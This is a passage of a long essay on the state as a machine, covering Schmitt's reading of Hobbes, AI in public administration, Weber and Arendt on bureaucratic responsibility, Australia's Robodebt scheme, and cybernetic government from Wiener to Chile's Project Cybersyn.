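In his 1938 book, Schmitt blamed Jewish thinkers for undermining Hobbes's state, chiefly the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. In Schmitt's account, Hobbes put public peace first and allowed private belief as an exception, whereas Spinoza, as a Jew and an outsider, put individual freedom first and made public peace merely a condition of it. Schmitt accused later Jewish writers of continuing this work. He even blamed Hobbes's choice of title. *Leviathan Rots* (Garton 2017) describes how Schmitt treated the sea monster of Jewish scripture as a foreign image that defeated Hobbes's purpose.

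Spinoza did defend freedom of thought more strongly than Hobbes, but his being Jewish does not explain why so many Christians wanted the same freedom. Protestant dissenters had their own reasons, and Schmitt himself argued that Immanuel Kant, who grew up in a devout Lutheran family, did much to remove moral content from the state.

Most of the argument does not depend on the antisemitic claim. Spinoza's origins have nothing to do with whether people make states, whether a sovereign can become part of a procedure or whether rulers with opposite aims can use the same efficient apparatus. And people who are free to believe what they like do tend to organise around their beliefs.

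Schmitt's verdict on these events does depend on the claim, because he wanted to show that outsiders had wrecked a state that would otherwise have held together. Without outsiders to blame, he would have to trace the demand for private conscience to the state's own subjects and to Hobbes, who thought no one can command belief. He would then have to explain why a state that could not survive its own subjects' wishes was worth restoring.

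### Replies on behalf of conscience and of Hobbes

A liberal can accept much of Schmitt's description and still regard the neutral state as an achievement. A Catholic and a Calvinist who will never agree about the Mass can use the same court if the judge does not ask them about it. The state then gives them the neutral ground that Schmitt thought Europeans had always failed to find. Garton adds that liberalism did not attack Hobbes's theory from outside, since liberal constitutions themselves rest on his idea of a social contract. But *Hobbes, Schmitt, and the paradox of religious liberality* (Fischer 2010) raises a difficulty for liberals too, since the state cannot force believers to be tolerant.

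Private conscience can also protect people when someone does capture the machine. Before the Second World War, Dutch towns recorded their residents' religion for ordinary administrative purposes. After 1940 the German occupiers used these registers to find Jews. Schmitt's account fits the registers, which worked as efficiently for the occupiers as they had for Dutch officials. But the people who forged identity papers, and those who set fire to the Amsterdam registry in March 1943, acted on the kind of private judgement he blamed for ruining the state.

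Scholars of Hobbes have a different objection, that his sovereign is a person who decides, not a mechanism. When subjects disagree about what a law means, someone has to settle the matter, which a mechanism such as a watch cannot do. Schmitt had said much the same in 1922, when he called Hobbes's thought "personalistic". He returned to this view in a 1965 essay, which appears in English as Endnotes' *Remarks And Notes On Recent Interpretations Of Leviathan*. *Automatic Leviathan* (Guilhot, 2020), a study of Schmitt's later writings on technology, calls this a complete reversal. Schmitt now held that Hobbes was no technocrat and had placed the soul of the state outside and above its machinery.

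Stanton (2010) argues that the individualism Schmitt found in Hobbes's account of conscience is an illusion. Specialists disagree about the value of Schmitt's reading as a whole. According to Motuzaite, in *Die vielen Gestalten des Thomas Hobbes in der Deutung von Carl Schmitt*, Rumpf praised it, while Kersting thought it had uncovered nothing new in Hobbes.

The objection about the sovereign is sound, and it fits Hobbes's statement that the commonwealth has no will except its sovereign's. But it weakens Schmitt's reading of *Leviathan* more than it weakens his account of what happened to states afterwards. A modern British monarch, unlike Hobbes's sovereign, cannot in practice refuse to sign a law.

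### Would a state run by AI be neutral?

The mathematician Alexander Gamburd applied Schmitt's 1938 book to AI in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (September 2026). He was responding to OpenAI's announcement that some ten thousand AI agents had proved, in 88 hours, that the equations describing the flow of fluids can break down in a finite time. The proof was 166 pages long, with 616,000 lines of code that let a computer check every step. As far as Gamburd knew, nobody had yet read all of it.

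Schmitt described a command mechanism whose truth and justice lie in its technical perfection. Gamburd thinks mathematics will be subject to such a mechanism if mathematicians accept results that none of them can understand. He welcomes the private judgement that Schmitt deplored, because it leaves mathematicians free to reject such results.

Schmitt's description fits government decisions better than mathematical proofs. Anyone with the code can rerun the check on a computer-checked proof, so nobody has to accept it on OpenAI's authority. But if an AI system at a benefits office classifies a man as fit to work, he can't check the result this way, because no exact rule defines how ill someone must be to be unfit for work. He can only accept the decision or appeal to someone with the power to change it.

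Another recent work, Urbanomic's *The State as Simulation*, describes Hobbes's state as literally an artificial intelligence, with a will distinct from its sovereign's. Hobbes did not go that far, but the description raises a difficulty for applying Schmitt's argument to AI, because a machine with aims of its own would not be a neutral tool.

Today's AI systems are not neutral tools either, whether or not they have wills. A card index works the same way whatever its owner wants from it, but developers train AI models to favour some kinds of conduct and refuse others, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution. Suppose the law grants a benefit to anyone who cannot do "suitable work", and a claimant's medical records are incomplete. Under the same law and minister, one model may resolve the doubt in his favour where another would not. If a new government then asks for a list of claimants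 who have joined protests, one model may produce it and another may refuse.

A refusal of this kind is only as secure as the training behind it. Anyone with a copy of the model and enough computing power can retrain it for good or bad purposes. Schmitt's argument about capture therefore still applies, but a party that wanted to capture such a state would also need to control the training.

A private company that trains the model comes close to the kind of group Schmitt complained about, since it influences how a ministry treats people while the minister answers for the results. Gamburd quotes a May 2026 papal encyclical warning that making AI more moral is not enough if only a few people decide what that morality is. A government could reduce this problem by writing the model's instructions itself and defending them in parliament. The model would still not be neutral, but voters would know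 whom to blame for its values.

In his 1965 essay, Schmitt denied that a traffic light makes a decision when it turns red. He thought the decision lay outside the machine, and said the question to ask about any such machine is who programs it. Guilhot replies that a system's design extends an earlier decision and also hides it. If pedestrians have to wait ninety seconds at a crossing, for instance, an engineer has probably put cars first, and the pedestrians could find the engineer and object.

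It is harder to know whom to ask about a trained model's answers. Its developers choose the training but not each answer, and they often learn how it behaves only by testing it. If it rates a claimant as less credible because he writes in short, angry sentences, this may be a tendency that nobody chose and that neither the ministry nor the company knows about.

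## Weber to Arendt: bureaucracy as rule by Nobody

The sociologist Max Weber, whose lectures Schmitt attended in Munich, compared the state's administration to a machine before Schmitt did. He made the comparison in a long study of bureaucracy, published after his death in 1920, which also explained why bureaucracy had displaced other forms of administration and why he thought it would be almost impossible to dismantle. The political theorist Hannah Arendt later argued that a state run this way is ruled by "Nobody".

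### Why bureaucracy wins

Many earlier states relied on people who governed in their spare time or for profit. An English justice of the peace was usually a landowner who judged his neighbours without pay. A French tax farmer paid the king a fixed sum for the right to collect a tax, and kept whatever he collected above that sum. In Weber's essay on bureaucracy, translated in *From Max Weber* (1946), the official has specialised training, a salary and a fixed area of responsibility. He follows written rules, answers to a superior and keeps files that belong to the office.

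The official lives on a salary, so he gains nothing by collecting more than the law allows. If he dies, his successor can use the files to take up his cases the next day. He applies the same rule to everyone, so merchants can work out in advance what they will owe. Weber thought bureaucracy was more precise, faster and cheaper than any other kind of administration, much as a factory machine outperforms work by hand. He added that a judge under fully bureaucratic justice would come close to a vending machine, where the files and the fee go in at the top and the verdict comes out at the bottom with its reasons.

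Weber thought that nobody could dismantle such an apparatus. Officials depend on it for their living, and each is only a "single cog" who cannot stop it alone. The public depends on it too. Pensioners, for example, would be destitute within weeks if the pensions office closed. Anyone who seizes power also needs it. Weber observed that an enemy occupying a country has to replace only the top officials, because the rest carry on working. Followers of the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin hoped to end domination by destroying the files, but Weber replied that people would keep following the rules out of habit.

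In 1918 Weber called bureaucracy a living machine. He feared that bureaucracy and the lifeless machines in factories were together building a shell of bondage in which people might one day be as powerless as the peasants of ancient Egypt. He did not suggest that lifeless machines might take over the officials' work.

Weber still thought somebody was responsible for what a bureaucracy did. In a 1919 lecture on politics as a vocation, he said that an official who thinks an order is wrong should object to it. If his superior insists, the official should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. The politician at the top must then take personal responsibility for the order. Weber believed that without this self-denial among officials the whole apparatus would collapse. But he knew that a minister is often an amateur who can decide only on the basis of what experts tell him.

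### A tyranny without a tyrant

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt described absolute monarchy as the nation-state's first form of government and bureaucracy as its last. Rule by one man had given way to rule by nobody, which she warned could be among the cruellest kinds of rule. In *On Violence* (1969), she contrasted bureaucracy with the forms of government Greek philosophers had identified, in which one person, a few or many ruled. In a bureaucracy, she argued, an intricate system of offices rules, and no one in it can be held responsible. Political thinkers had traditionally called a government tyrannical if it did not have to account for itself. By that standard, Arendt wrote, bureaucracy is the worst tyranny, because no one can be asked to answer for what it does.

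Arendt wrote in The New York Review of Books that in a fully developed bureaucracy "there is nobody left with whom one could argue". A tyrant's subjects can at least petition him or plot to overthrow him, but a woman whose pension stops because of a rule may hear from every clerk she asks, truthfully, that he did not make the rule and cannot change it. Arendt thought the absence of anyone to argue with helped to explain the student revolts of the 1960s. As Kušar points out, she understood power as people's agreement to act together, and violence as a substitute for it. People who can neither act together nor find an opponent may therefore turn to violence.

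Arendt's argument combines two complaints, that a citizen cannot find anyone to argue with and that nobody is responsible. The first can be true without the second. If a minister approved a pension rule at a private meeting, he is responsible for it even if no clerk at the counter knows he approved it. Arendt needed this distinction because she had already written about a bureaucrat whom she held fully responsible.

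### The cog in court

Adolf Eichmann organised the transports that took Jews from across Europe to the death camps. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, his defence presented him as a small cog in a large machine. Arendt, who reported on the trial, took up this argument in a 1964 lecture, *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*. She accepted that anyone who describes a political system has to treat the people in it as replaceable cogs, and she repeated that bureaucracy is rule by nobody. But she argued that a court tries a person, not a system. If the defendant says he was only a cog, the court can ask him why he became one or remained one.

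Arendt also denied that Eichmann had merely obeyed. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* she wrote that "in politics obedience and support are the same". In her view, a child can simply obey, but an adult who obeys a government supports it, and no ruler can do much without that support. If enough officials withdraw it, a government may fall without a fight.

Historians have since found that Eichmann was less of a cog than Arendt supposed. In recordings from the 1950s, when he was hiding in Argentina, he speaks as a committed Nazi proud of his work. This evidence undermines her portrait of him but not her reply to the cog defence, which holds even if the defendant really was a cog.

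Arendt hoped that officials under a criminal government would refuse orders they believed to be wrong, and that the apparatus would then collapse, as Weber had feared. This remedy requires officials who understand what they are doing and can refuse to do it. A clerk who refuses may lose his job while a colleague takes over his files, though Arendt could answer that the clerk has at least not taken part. But if the department gives his work to a computer, it no longer needs his support, so he cannot resist by withdrawing it.

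### Many hands

Few officials face a choice like Eichmann's. More often, each contributes a little to a decision that none of them would call his own. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*.

Thompson proposed to judge each official separately, by asking whether the official's acts or omissions helped cause the result and whether he acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson rejected two common alternatives. Weber's makes the person at the top responsible for everything, including what his staff hid from him. The other blames the organisation as a whole, so that either the typist is as guilty as the author of the plan or no individual is guilty.

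On this view, a person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. If ten officials knowingly sign an unlawful order, each can be fully to blame. An official is still responsible for signing even if someone else would have signed in his place. Ignorance excuses him only if he had no reason to ask.

Outsiders can rarely apply these tests, because they do not know who read which memo. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an exception, because a royal commission, a public inquiry that can legally compel evidence, obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses.

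### How Robodebt made debts

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. By law, a person's entitlement depended on her earnings in each fortnight. The tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid her over a longer period, often a year. The system divided that amount equally among the fortnights and treated the result as her income in each one.

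Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she has no income while she is on benefit. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. The system spreads her earnings over the year:

$13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 a fortnight.

It then concludes that the government overpaid her in each fortnight on benefit:

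($500 − $100) × 0.5 = $200, and $200 × 13 = $2,600.

A penalty of 10% could bring this to $2,860, although she owes nothing.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked their employers for details. Robodebt changed this, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times (2023). The government now planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about fourteen times as many as officers would have reviewed for the same period. Recipients had to disprove the debts themselves, online, for work they had done up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them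 to keep payslips for six months.

At first the department's staff left the compliance section's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In trials in 2015 only about 40% of recipients had made contact. The department could therefore expect that many people would never reply, some because they had moved house, and that the system would then average their incomes and raise debts against them. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that in the online phase there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them.

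The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach's judgment approving the victims' compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). One victim, Felicity de Somerville, told reporters that in 2017 the benefits agency took $11,500 from her bank account without warning, although she had agreed to a payment plan. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that she could not afford medical care for her daughter afterwards. Beach noted many documented deaths connected with the debts.

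### Who knew

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services, the department in charge of benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 a briefing for ministers mentioned that Social Services thought the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the briefing. The cabinet then approved a proposal that officials had drafted by early March. It did not mention averaging, said no new legislation was needed and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

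Tribunals later rejected debts based on averaging alone, but the department carried on. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the head of Human Services in early 2017 that people were receiving demands for money they did not owe. She did what Weber expects of an official who thinks an order is wrong. The scheme continued until November 2019, although the royal commission concluded that its unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017 and that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it then.

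The royal commission reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate (SBS, *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*), but it opened an investigation in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026.

| Person | Position | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison | Minister for social services | The royal commission found that he allowed the cabinet to be misled; the NACC found no corruption |
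| Alan Tudge | Minister for human services from 2016 | The royal commission found that he abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism; it did not refer him to the NACC |
| Mark Withnell | General manager at Human Services | The NACC found that he corruptly misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary at Social Services | The NACC found that she corruptly misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, in 2017 |
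| Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino | Senior public servants | The NACC found no corruption |

Morrison and Tudge rejected the royal commission's criticisms. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that Campbell, the former head of Human Services, had breached the public service's code of conduct, but she had already left the service. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law so that former heads of agencies could still face a disciplinary finding.

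Nobody has gone to prison. The NACC explains in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* that it did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence. Key admissions they made to its investigators cannot be used in a criminal trial. Its questioning powers were better suited to finding out who had done what than to having them punished.

### Nobody, or somebody?

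People who received a Robodebt letter in late 2016, when the online system was new, had almost exactly the experience Arendt described for citizens under rule by Nobody. The letter didn't include a phone number for the people who handled such cases, and compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website.

Arendt's claim that nobody can be responsible does not fit Robodebt. Particular people proposed averaging, removed it from the description given to the cabinet and misled the Ombudsman. There was nobody to argue with partly because somebody chose to omit the telephone number. Thompson's tests also help with Morrison's case. The royal commission found that he knew the plan involved averaging and had read that it needed legislation. When a new version contradicted this without explanation, he did not ask why. He had such good reason to ask that ignorance is a weak excuse,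 though his failure to do so was not the corruption the NACC was looking for.

Both the minister and his officials failed in their roles under Weber's division of labour. Morrison told the royal commission that he set the policy direction and expected officials to "get on and deliver it". A minister can govern this way only if officials tell him when the policy is unlawful and he listens. Morrison received the warning, but the next document omitted it, and neither he nor his officials put it back.

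The victims eventually found somebody to hold to account by suing the Commonwealth of Australia, as the federal state is called in law. They alleged misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that an official commits only if he knows he is acting unlawfully or does not care whether he is. The parties settled, so no court decided whether any official had committed it. Beach thought the outcome of a trial would have depended mainly on the states of mind of five senior officials. If the victims had proved their case against them, he thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to make the Commonwealth liable too, either as the officials' employer or because they had acted as its representatives. Like the lawyers in the Norwich case of 1481, he looked for a guilty mind among human beings and then attributed the result to an artificial person.

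Arendt's account leaves out that, because the state is a legal person, a citizen who cannot discover which official wronged her can still sue the state, which cannot defend itself by saying it was only a cog. Under the 2026 Robodebt settlement, the Commonwealth must provide up to $475 million in compensation, in addition to the $112 million it paid under a settlement the court approved in 2021. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people have registered for a share, and the government's total bill is more than $2.4 billion. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion.

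But suing took years, and the money comes from taxpayers, including the victims. The Commonwealth also cannot answer the question that Arendt's court asks the cog, because only the officials and ministers can explain why they went on.

### From averaging to AI

Robodebt did not use AI. Its rule was simple enough for lawyers to find the fault on paper before the system sent any letters. Faults are often harder to find in a model that has learned from past cases.

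Amsterdam had this problem with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. In June 2025 Guo, Geiger and Braun described the project in MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The developers adjusted the training data to correct this. When the city tried the revised model on real applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and the city dropped the model.

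No one in Amsterdam had chosen either bias, so Thompson's question about who knew would have had no useful answer at the start. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap in such cases. But the city could still be responsible for testing the model and acting on the results, and it did both. Human Services had far less excuse because it introduced the online system without properly evaluating its own trials.

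The royal commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit such systems. Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*, say the government accepted all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. But in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, from March 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation. The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes of such failures. Robodebt is evidence for his view, since pressure to save money was one reason the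 department removed its human checks.

Tax offices are under similar pressure. The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025. That November it began introducing AI agents from the software company Salesforce in several offices, including the one that hears taxpayers' appeals. According to Salesforce, the agents may not make final decisions or pay out money. A taxpayer can therefore still argue with a human official, provided the official has time to read the case and authority to overrule the software. Robodebt also had human compliance officers, but they were instructed to send people back to the website.

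## Government as a control system: from Wiener to Project Cybersyn

For years the Australian government had information about Robodebt's mistakes but did not use it to correct them. In the 1940s, mathematicians and engineers began to develop a general theory of how machines and animals make such corrections, and some of their readers applied it to governments.

The central idea was feedback, in which the results of a system's actions affect what it does next. A thermostat has feedback because it responds to the room's temperature, whether the cold comes from the weather or an open window. A timer that runs the boiler from six to nine every morning has no feedback, so it will heat the house even during a heatwave.

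Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called the new field cybernetics, from the Greek word for a steersman. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) defined feedback as controlling a machine by "its actual performance rather than its expected performance". A lift door, for example, should open because the lift has arrived, not because it was due.

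Wiener had worked on anti-aircraft fire during the Second World War, and he used a gun as an example of how feedback can go wrong. In cold weather the grease stiffens and the gun turns too slowly, so engineers add a device that measures how far it has fallen behind and gives it an extra push. If the push is too hard, the gun swings past its target and back again, and the swings may grow until nobody can aim it.

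### Father Dubarle's governing machine

Wiener first set out the theory in *Cybernetics* (1948), a largely technical book. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and philosopher, reviewed it in Le Monde on 28 December 1948. Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010) describes the review as a dystopia from the birth of computing. The review, reprinted in full in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), begins with machines that engineers had built or thought they could build. One predicted where a pilot under fire would fly next, and others would play chess or run a postal cheque office. Dubarle then imagined a machine that would collect information on production and markets, estimate how people would react and work out the state's best decision.

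He called this a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would treat politics as a game in the mathematical sense, with the state as the best-informed player. Anyone who opposed the state would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and co-operation with its plan. The state would need no violence, because it would have foreseen every move. If hauliers threatened to strike, for instance, it would already have arranged for other lorries.

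Dubarle did not expect such a machine soon, because people change the rules of the game as they play it. Opinion polls had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. Dubarle thought the machine's predictions would be stable only if most people understood too little to upset them, or willingly left the decisions to a few. The world therefore risked "a prodigious Leviathan" that made Hobbes's look like a "pleasant joke".

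Wiener quoted the review at length. In the 1954 revised edition, he answered that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He saw a danger that some people would use such machines to control the rest, or that leaders would adopt political methods as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He thought both sides in the Cold War already had a sort of governing machine, made up of planners who applied game theory mechanically.

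The claim that such machines are too crude to be dangerous by themselves was about the computers of the 1950s, and AI systems are now far more capable. The warning about the machines' owners applies at any level of capability.

Wiener also thought that a machine could be made of people. When an organisation uses people "as cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, it matters little that they are flesh and blood. He counted government bureaus, armies and corporations among these machines, an idea Runciman later developed into a history of the state. In the first edition, Wiener had protested against organisations in which all orders come from above and none return. Besides being inhuman, such an organisation has no feedback, so a soldier who may only obey cannot report that the map is wrong.

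Wiener compared decision-making machines, whether or not they can learn, to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, while one that can learn may not decide as its owners would. Australia's Robodebt scheme was literal in this way, since it brought in the money the government wanted by taking it from people who had not been overpaid.

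### Steering on late information

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist from Prague who began teaching at MIT in 1943, met Wiener there and based a theory of government on feedback. His book *The Nerves of Government* (1963) treats governing as a problem of steering more than of power. Hobbes had compared reward and punishment to nerves because they make officials act, but Deutsch was more interested in whether news of the results gets back to the government.

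Seibel (2012), in *Berechnendes Regieren*, describes the circuit Deutsch drew. The state's "receptors", such as its statisticians and diplomats, take in information. Officials filter it and pass it to a centre, which compares it with memories of earlier successes and failures and issues orders. The effects of those orders then reach the receptors as new information. Deutsch used four terms to explain how well a system of this kind can follow a moving target:

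- Load is how far and how fast the target moves.
- Lag is the delay between information about the target and the action that responds to it.
- Gain is the size of the correction the system makes for a given error.
- Lead is how far beyond its latest information the system can correctly predict the target's position.

Economic policy is a good example, because it aims to damp swings in the economy. As American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* explains, when the economy overheats, the central bank raises interest rates and the government raises taxes or spends less. Suppose inflation has been steady at 10% and a government wants 2%. Every six months, it acts to remove half the excess it sees. If its figures are up to date, it cuts inflation by four points, then two, then one, gradually approaching its target.

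Now suppose its figures are a year old. At each of its first three decisions it still sees 10%, and cuts four points:

10 − 4 − 4 − 4 = −2.

Prices are now falling, but the latest inflation figure is 6%, so the government cuts another two points. By the time it sees the effect, it has to push hard in the other direction.

| Time | Current figures, removing half the excess | Year-old figures, removing half | Year-old figures, removing a quarter |
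|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 year | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| 2 years | 2.5% | −4% | 2.5% |
| 3 years | 2.1% | −2% | 1% |
| 4 years | 2% | 4% | 1% |

In the last column the government has reduced the gain, so it brings inflation down more slowly in the first year but overshoots by about one point instead of six. More lead would also help. If officials allowed for the cuts they had already made and for their figures being a year old, they could estimate current inflation and decide almost as if they had current figures. A jump in the oil price would add to the load and spoil the estimate.

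Deutsch also used feedback to define power. As Katzenstein (2014) summarizes it in *Karl Deutsch*, power lets someone talk instead of listening and act out old habits instead of changing them, so a powerful person or state does not have to learn. The Australian government did not have to learn from Robodebt's early failures because the people who received the letters bore the consequences.

Deutsch thought this advantage dangerous to those who have it, because a government that never has to listen may lose the ability to do so. He suggested that one could write the history of revolutions as a history of badly informed governments. Seibel, explaining the argument, adds that the great empires may have fallen because they had too much power.

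Critics of this theory have asked where the target comes from. Nothing in the inflation example shows that 2% is better than 5%, which people with large fixed debts might prefer. Deutsch knew that goals change. He contrasted a torpedo, which can only pursue the goal its makers gave it, with real steering, which involves balancing a crew's goals against conditions at sea. But this doesn't explain who chooses the ship's destination. Katzenstein thinks the image suggests technocracy, with a captain alone on the bridge. According to Seibel, the elaborate plans that Deutsch's followers drew up mostly failed because people did not agree on what happiness or prosperity was. The theory's only firm advice was to preserve the capacity to learn, which a secret police force and a parliament could follow equally well.

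### Ashby's law and Beer's five levels

A government with current figures and an agreed goal may still face more kinds of trouble than it can handle. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called the number of different states something can be in its variety. Under his law of requisite variety, published in 1956, a regulator needs at least as much variety in its responses as the disturbances it has to counter. Suppose sixty things can go wrong in a factory and each needs its own remedy. A manager who has only twelve of the remedies cannot correct the other forty-eight faults, however clever he is.

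A minister in charge of 150 such factories might face 9,000 kinds of trouble. He can reduce what reaches him, by asking only for totals and averages, or he can increase the number of responses, by letting each factory deal with its own faults. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, wanted to do both. Beer (1972), in *Brain of the Firm*, divided any organisation that can survive in a changing environment into five levels, which he modelled on the human nervous system. A state-owned textile industry might have these:

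| Level | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| One | Do the work | The mills |
| Two | Stop the units from disrupting each other | Schedulers who share out dye and lorries |
| Three | Run the whole from day to day | The industry's managers |
| Four | Watch the outside world and plan | Analysts of cotton prices and new machinery |
| Five | Set policy, and decide when present and future needs conflict | The board |

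Each mill has the same five levels inside it, and the textile industry is a unit at level one of the national economy. Beer thought the higher levels should step in only when a lower one could not cope. This was as much a practical requirement as a political preference, because by Ashby's law a board that tried to run the mills itself would not have enough responses for all the situations that could arise in them.

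### What Chile built

In July 1971 Beer received a letter from Fernando Flores, a young engineer in the government of Chile's new Socialist president, Salvador Allende. Flores wanted to try Beer's ideas on a national scale. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012) begins its story with this letter. By the end of 1971 Allende's government had taken over more than 150 companies and did not have enough experienced managers to run them.

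Beer arrived in Santiago that November. According to Medina's *Designing freedom, regulating a nation*, he and a small Chilean team worked frantically for ten days on a plan to put before the president. Allende had trained as a doctor, and Beer explained the five levels to him by comparing them to the nervous system. Beer later recalled that he was about to say the fifth level was the president when Allende smiled and said, "At last, the people."

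The project was called Cybersyn, short for "cybernetic synergy". It had four parts, and the team got much further with some than with others.

The first was a communications network. Chile had only about fifty computers, too few to put one in every factory, so the project used telex machines, which send typed messages over a line. These included several hundred that the previous government had bought and left in storage. Each factory sent its figures to Santiago, where staff entered them into a single mainframe. Beer spoke of real-time control, but this meant daily at best.

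The second was a set of statistical programs called Cyberstride. Engineers visited a factory, drew a diagram of how it worked and chose about ten measurements to follow, such as fuel, stocks of raw material and the share of workers absent, which they took as a sign of morale. The programs turned each measurement into ratios. Suppose a cement works makes 800 tonnes a day, could make 1,000 with its present equipment, and could make 1,250 if the state removed a bottleneck. Then

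productivity = 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8,

latency = 1,000 ÷ 1,250 = 0.8,

performance = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The first ratio matters mainly to the plant itself, while planners can use the second to see what investment might gain. Because the ratios have no units, the same program could track the production of cement, cloth and fish.

Cyberstride then estimated whether a change was a chance variation, a lasting shift or the beginning of a trend. If it found a real problem, it alerted the factory first. The warning went up to the next level only if the factory failed to solve the problem within an agreed time. Engineers ran early versions of the programs on real data in 1972.

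The third part, an economic simulator called CHECO, was the least finished. It was meant to let ministers test a policy on a model of the economy before adopting it. The team wrote simple models of inflation and foreign exchange, but nobody was willing to rely on the results.

People remember Cybersyn mainly for its operations room. Medina (2024) records in *How to Manage a National Economy* that Gui Bonsiepe, the German designer who advised on the project, compared Cybersyn to "a science fiction story". The six-sided room held seven swivel chairs of white fibreglass, with large buttons in their armrests for changing the display. It had no table or paper. The screens showed slides that draughtswomen had drawn by hand, although a computer appeared to control the display. The team finished a prototype around the end of 1972, and Allende came to see it, but the government never used it regularly.

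By May 1973 about a quarter of the nationalised enterprises had joined Cybersyn to some degree, and together they earned about half of the nationalised sector's revenue. Medina writes that the system was never completely implemented.

### The October strike

The telex network had its most important test before the rest of Project Cybersyn was ready. In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike against the government, and shopkeepers and many professionals joined it. Some 40,000 truck drivers stopped work, and Santiago depended on them for food and fuel.

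Flores and his colleagues set up a command centre with telex machines in the state development agency and linked it to smaller centres for sectors such as transport, energy and industry. At the height of the strike the network carried about 2,000 messages a day. A factory could report that it was running out of fuel, and someone in Santiago could look for a tanker and a road that strikers had not blocked. By one often-repeated account, the government used about 200 trucks to keep the capital supplied.

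Beer reported that a minister believed the government would have fallen on 17 October without these tools. That may be true of the telex machines, but the statistical programs, the simulator and the operations room played no real part. The telex messages did not end the strike, either. The truck owners went back to work a few days after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet at the start of November. Flores became minister of economics in the same reshuffle.

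The strike fits Ashby's law better than it fits Dubarle's governing machine. The government neither foresaw the hauliers' move nor calculated a reply. It survived because many people in factories and depots could tell each other what they had and what they needed, which gave the government far more responses than a minister could have thought of.

None of this helped with the economy's larger problems. By the middle of 1973 prices were rising at well over 200% a year. The government was printing money to cover its deficit, and the United States was restricting credit. Cyberstride tracked physical quantities such as coal and absences, and better information about these could not change either policy.

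On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government. Jets were firing rockets at the presidential palace by noon, and Allende was dead by two o'clock. Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn* that the coup ended both the political experiment and the cybernetic one. Soldiers later dismantled the operations room, and the new regime imprisoned Flores for three years.

### Participation or control?

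Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) describes Cybersyn's purpose as allowing "powerful men to make decisions" about production, labour and transport. The operations room was elsewhere in Santiago, not inside the ransacked palace, where the article says soldiers found it. A palace location would suit the article's description of Cybersyn, but Allende had ordered the room moved there only three days before the coup.

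Beer saw the project differently. He wanted workers to help draw the models of their own factories, since they knew the machines best, and he hoped that their committees would one day use rooms like the one in Santiago. He also proposed a dial for people's homes, which the government never introduced. People would turn it towards "happy" or "unhappy" while a politician spoke on television, and the studio would see the total at once.

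The rule about warnings is the best evidence for Beer's reading, because a system designed only for central control would not have given the factory time to solve a problem before anyone above heard of it. But the practice was less democratic than the plan. The engineers who made the models talked mostly to managers, and workers had little say in what Cyberstride measured. The rule was also only a setting in a program, so a minister who wanted every warning immediately could have had it changed quickly, and the workers could not have stopped him. Chile's system could have served either purpose, depending on the people in charge, as Wiener had warned.

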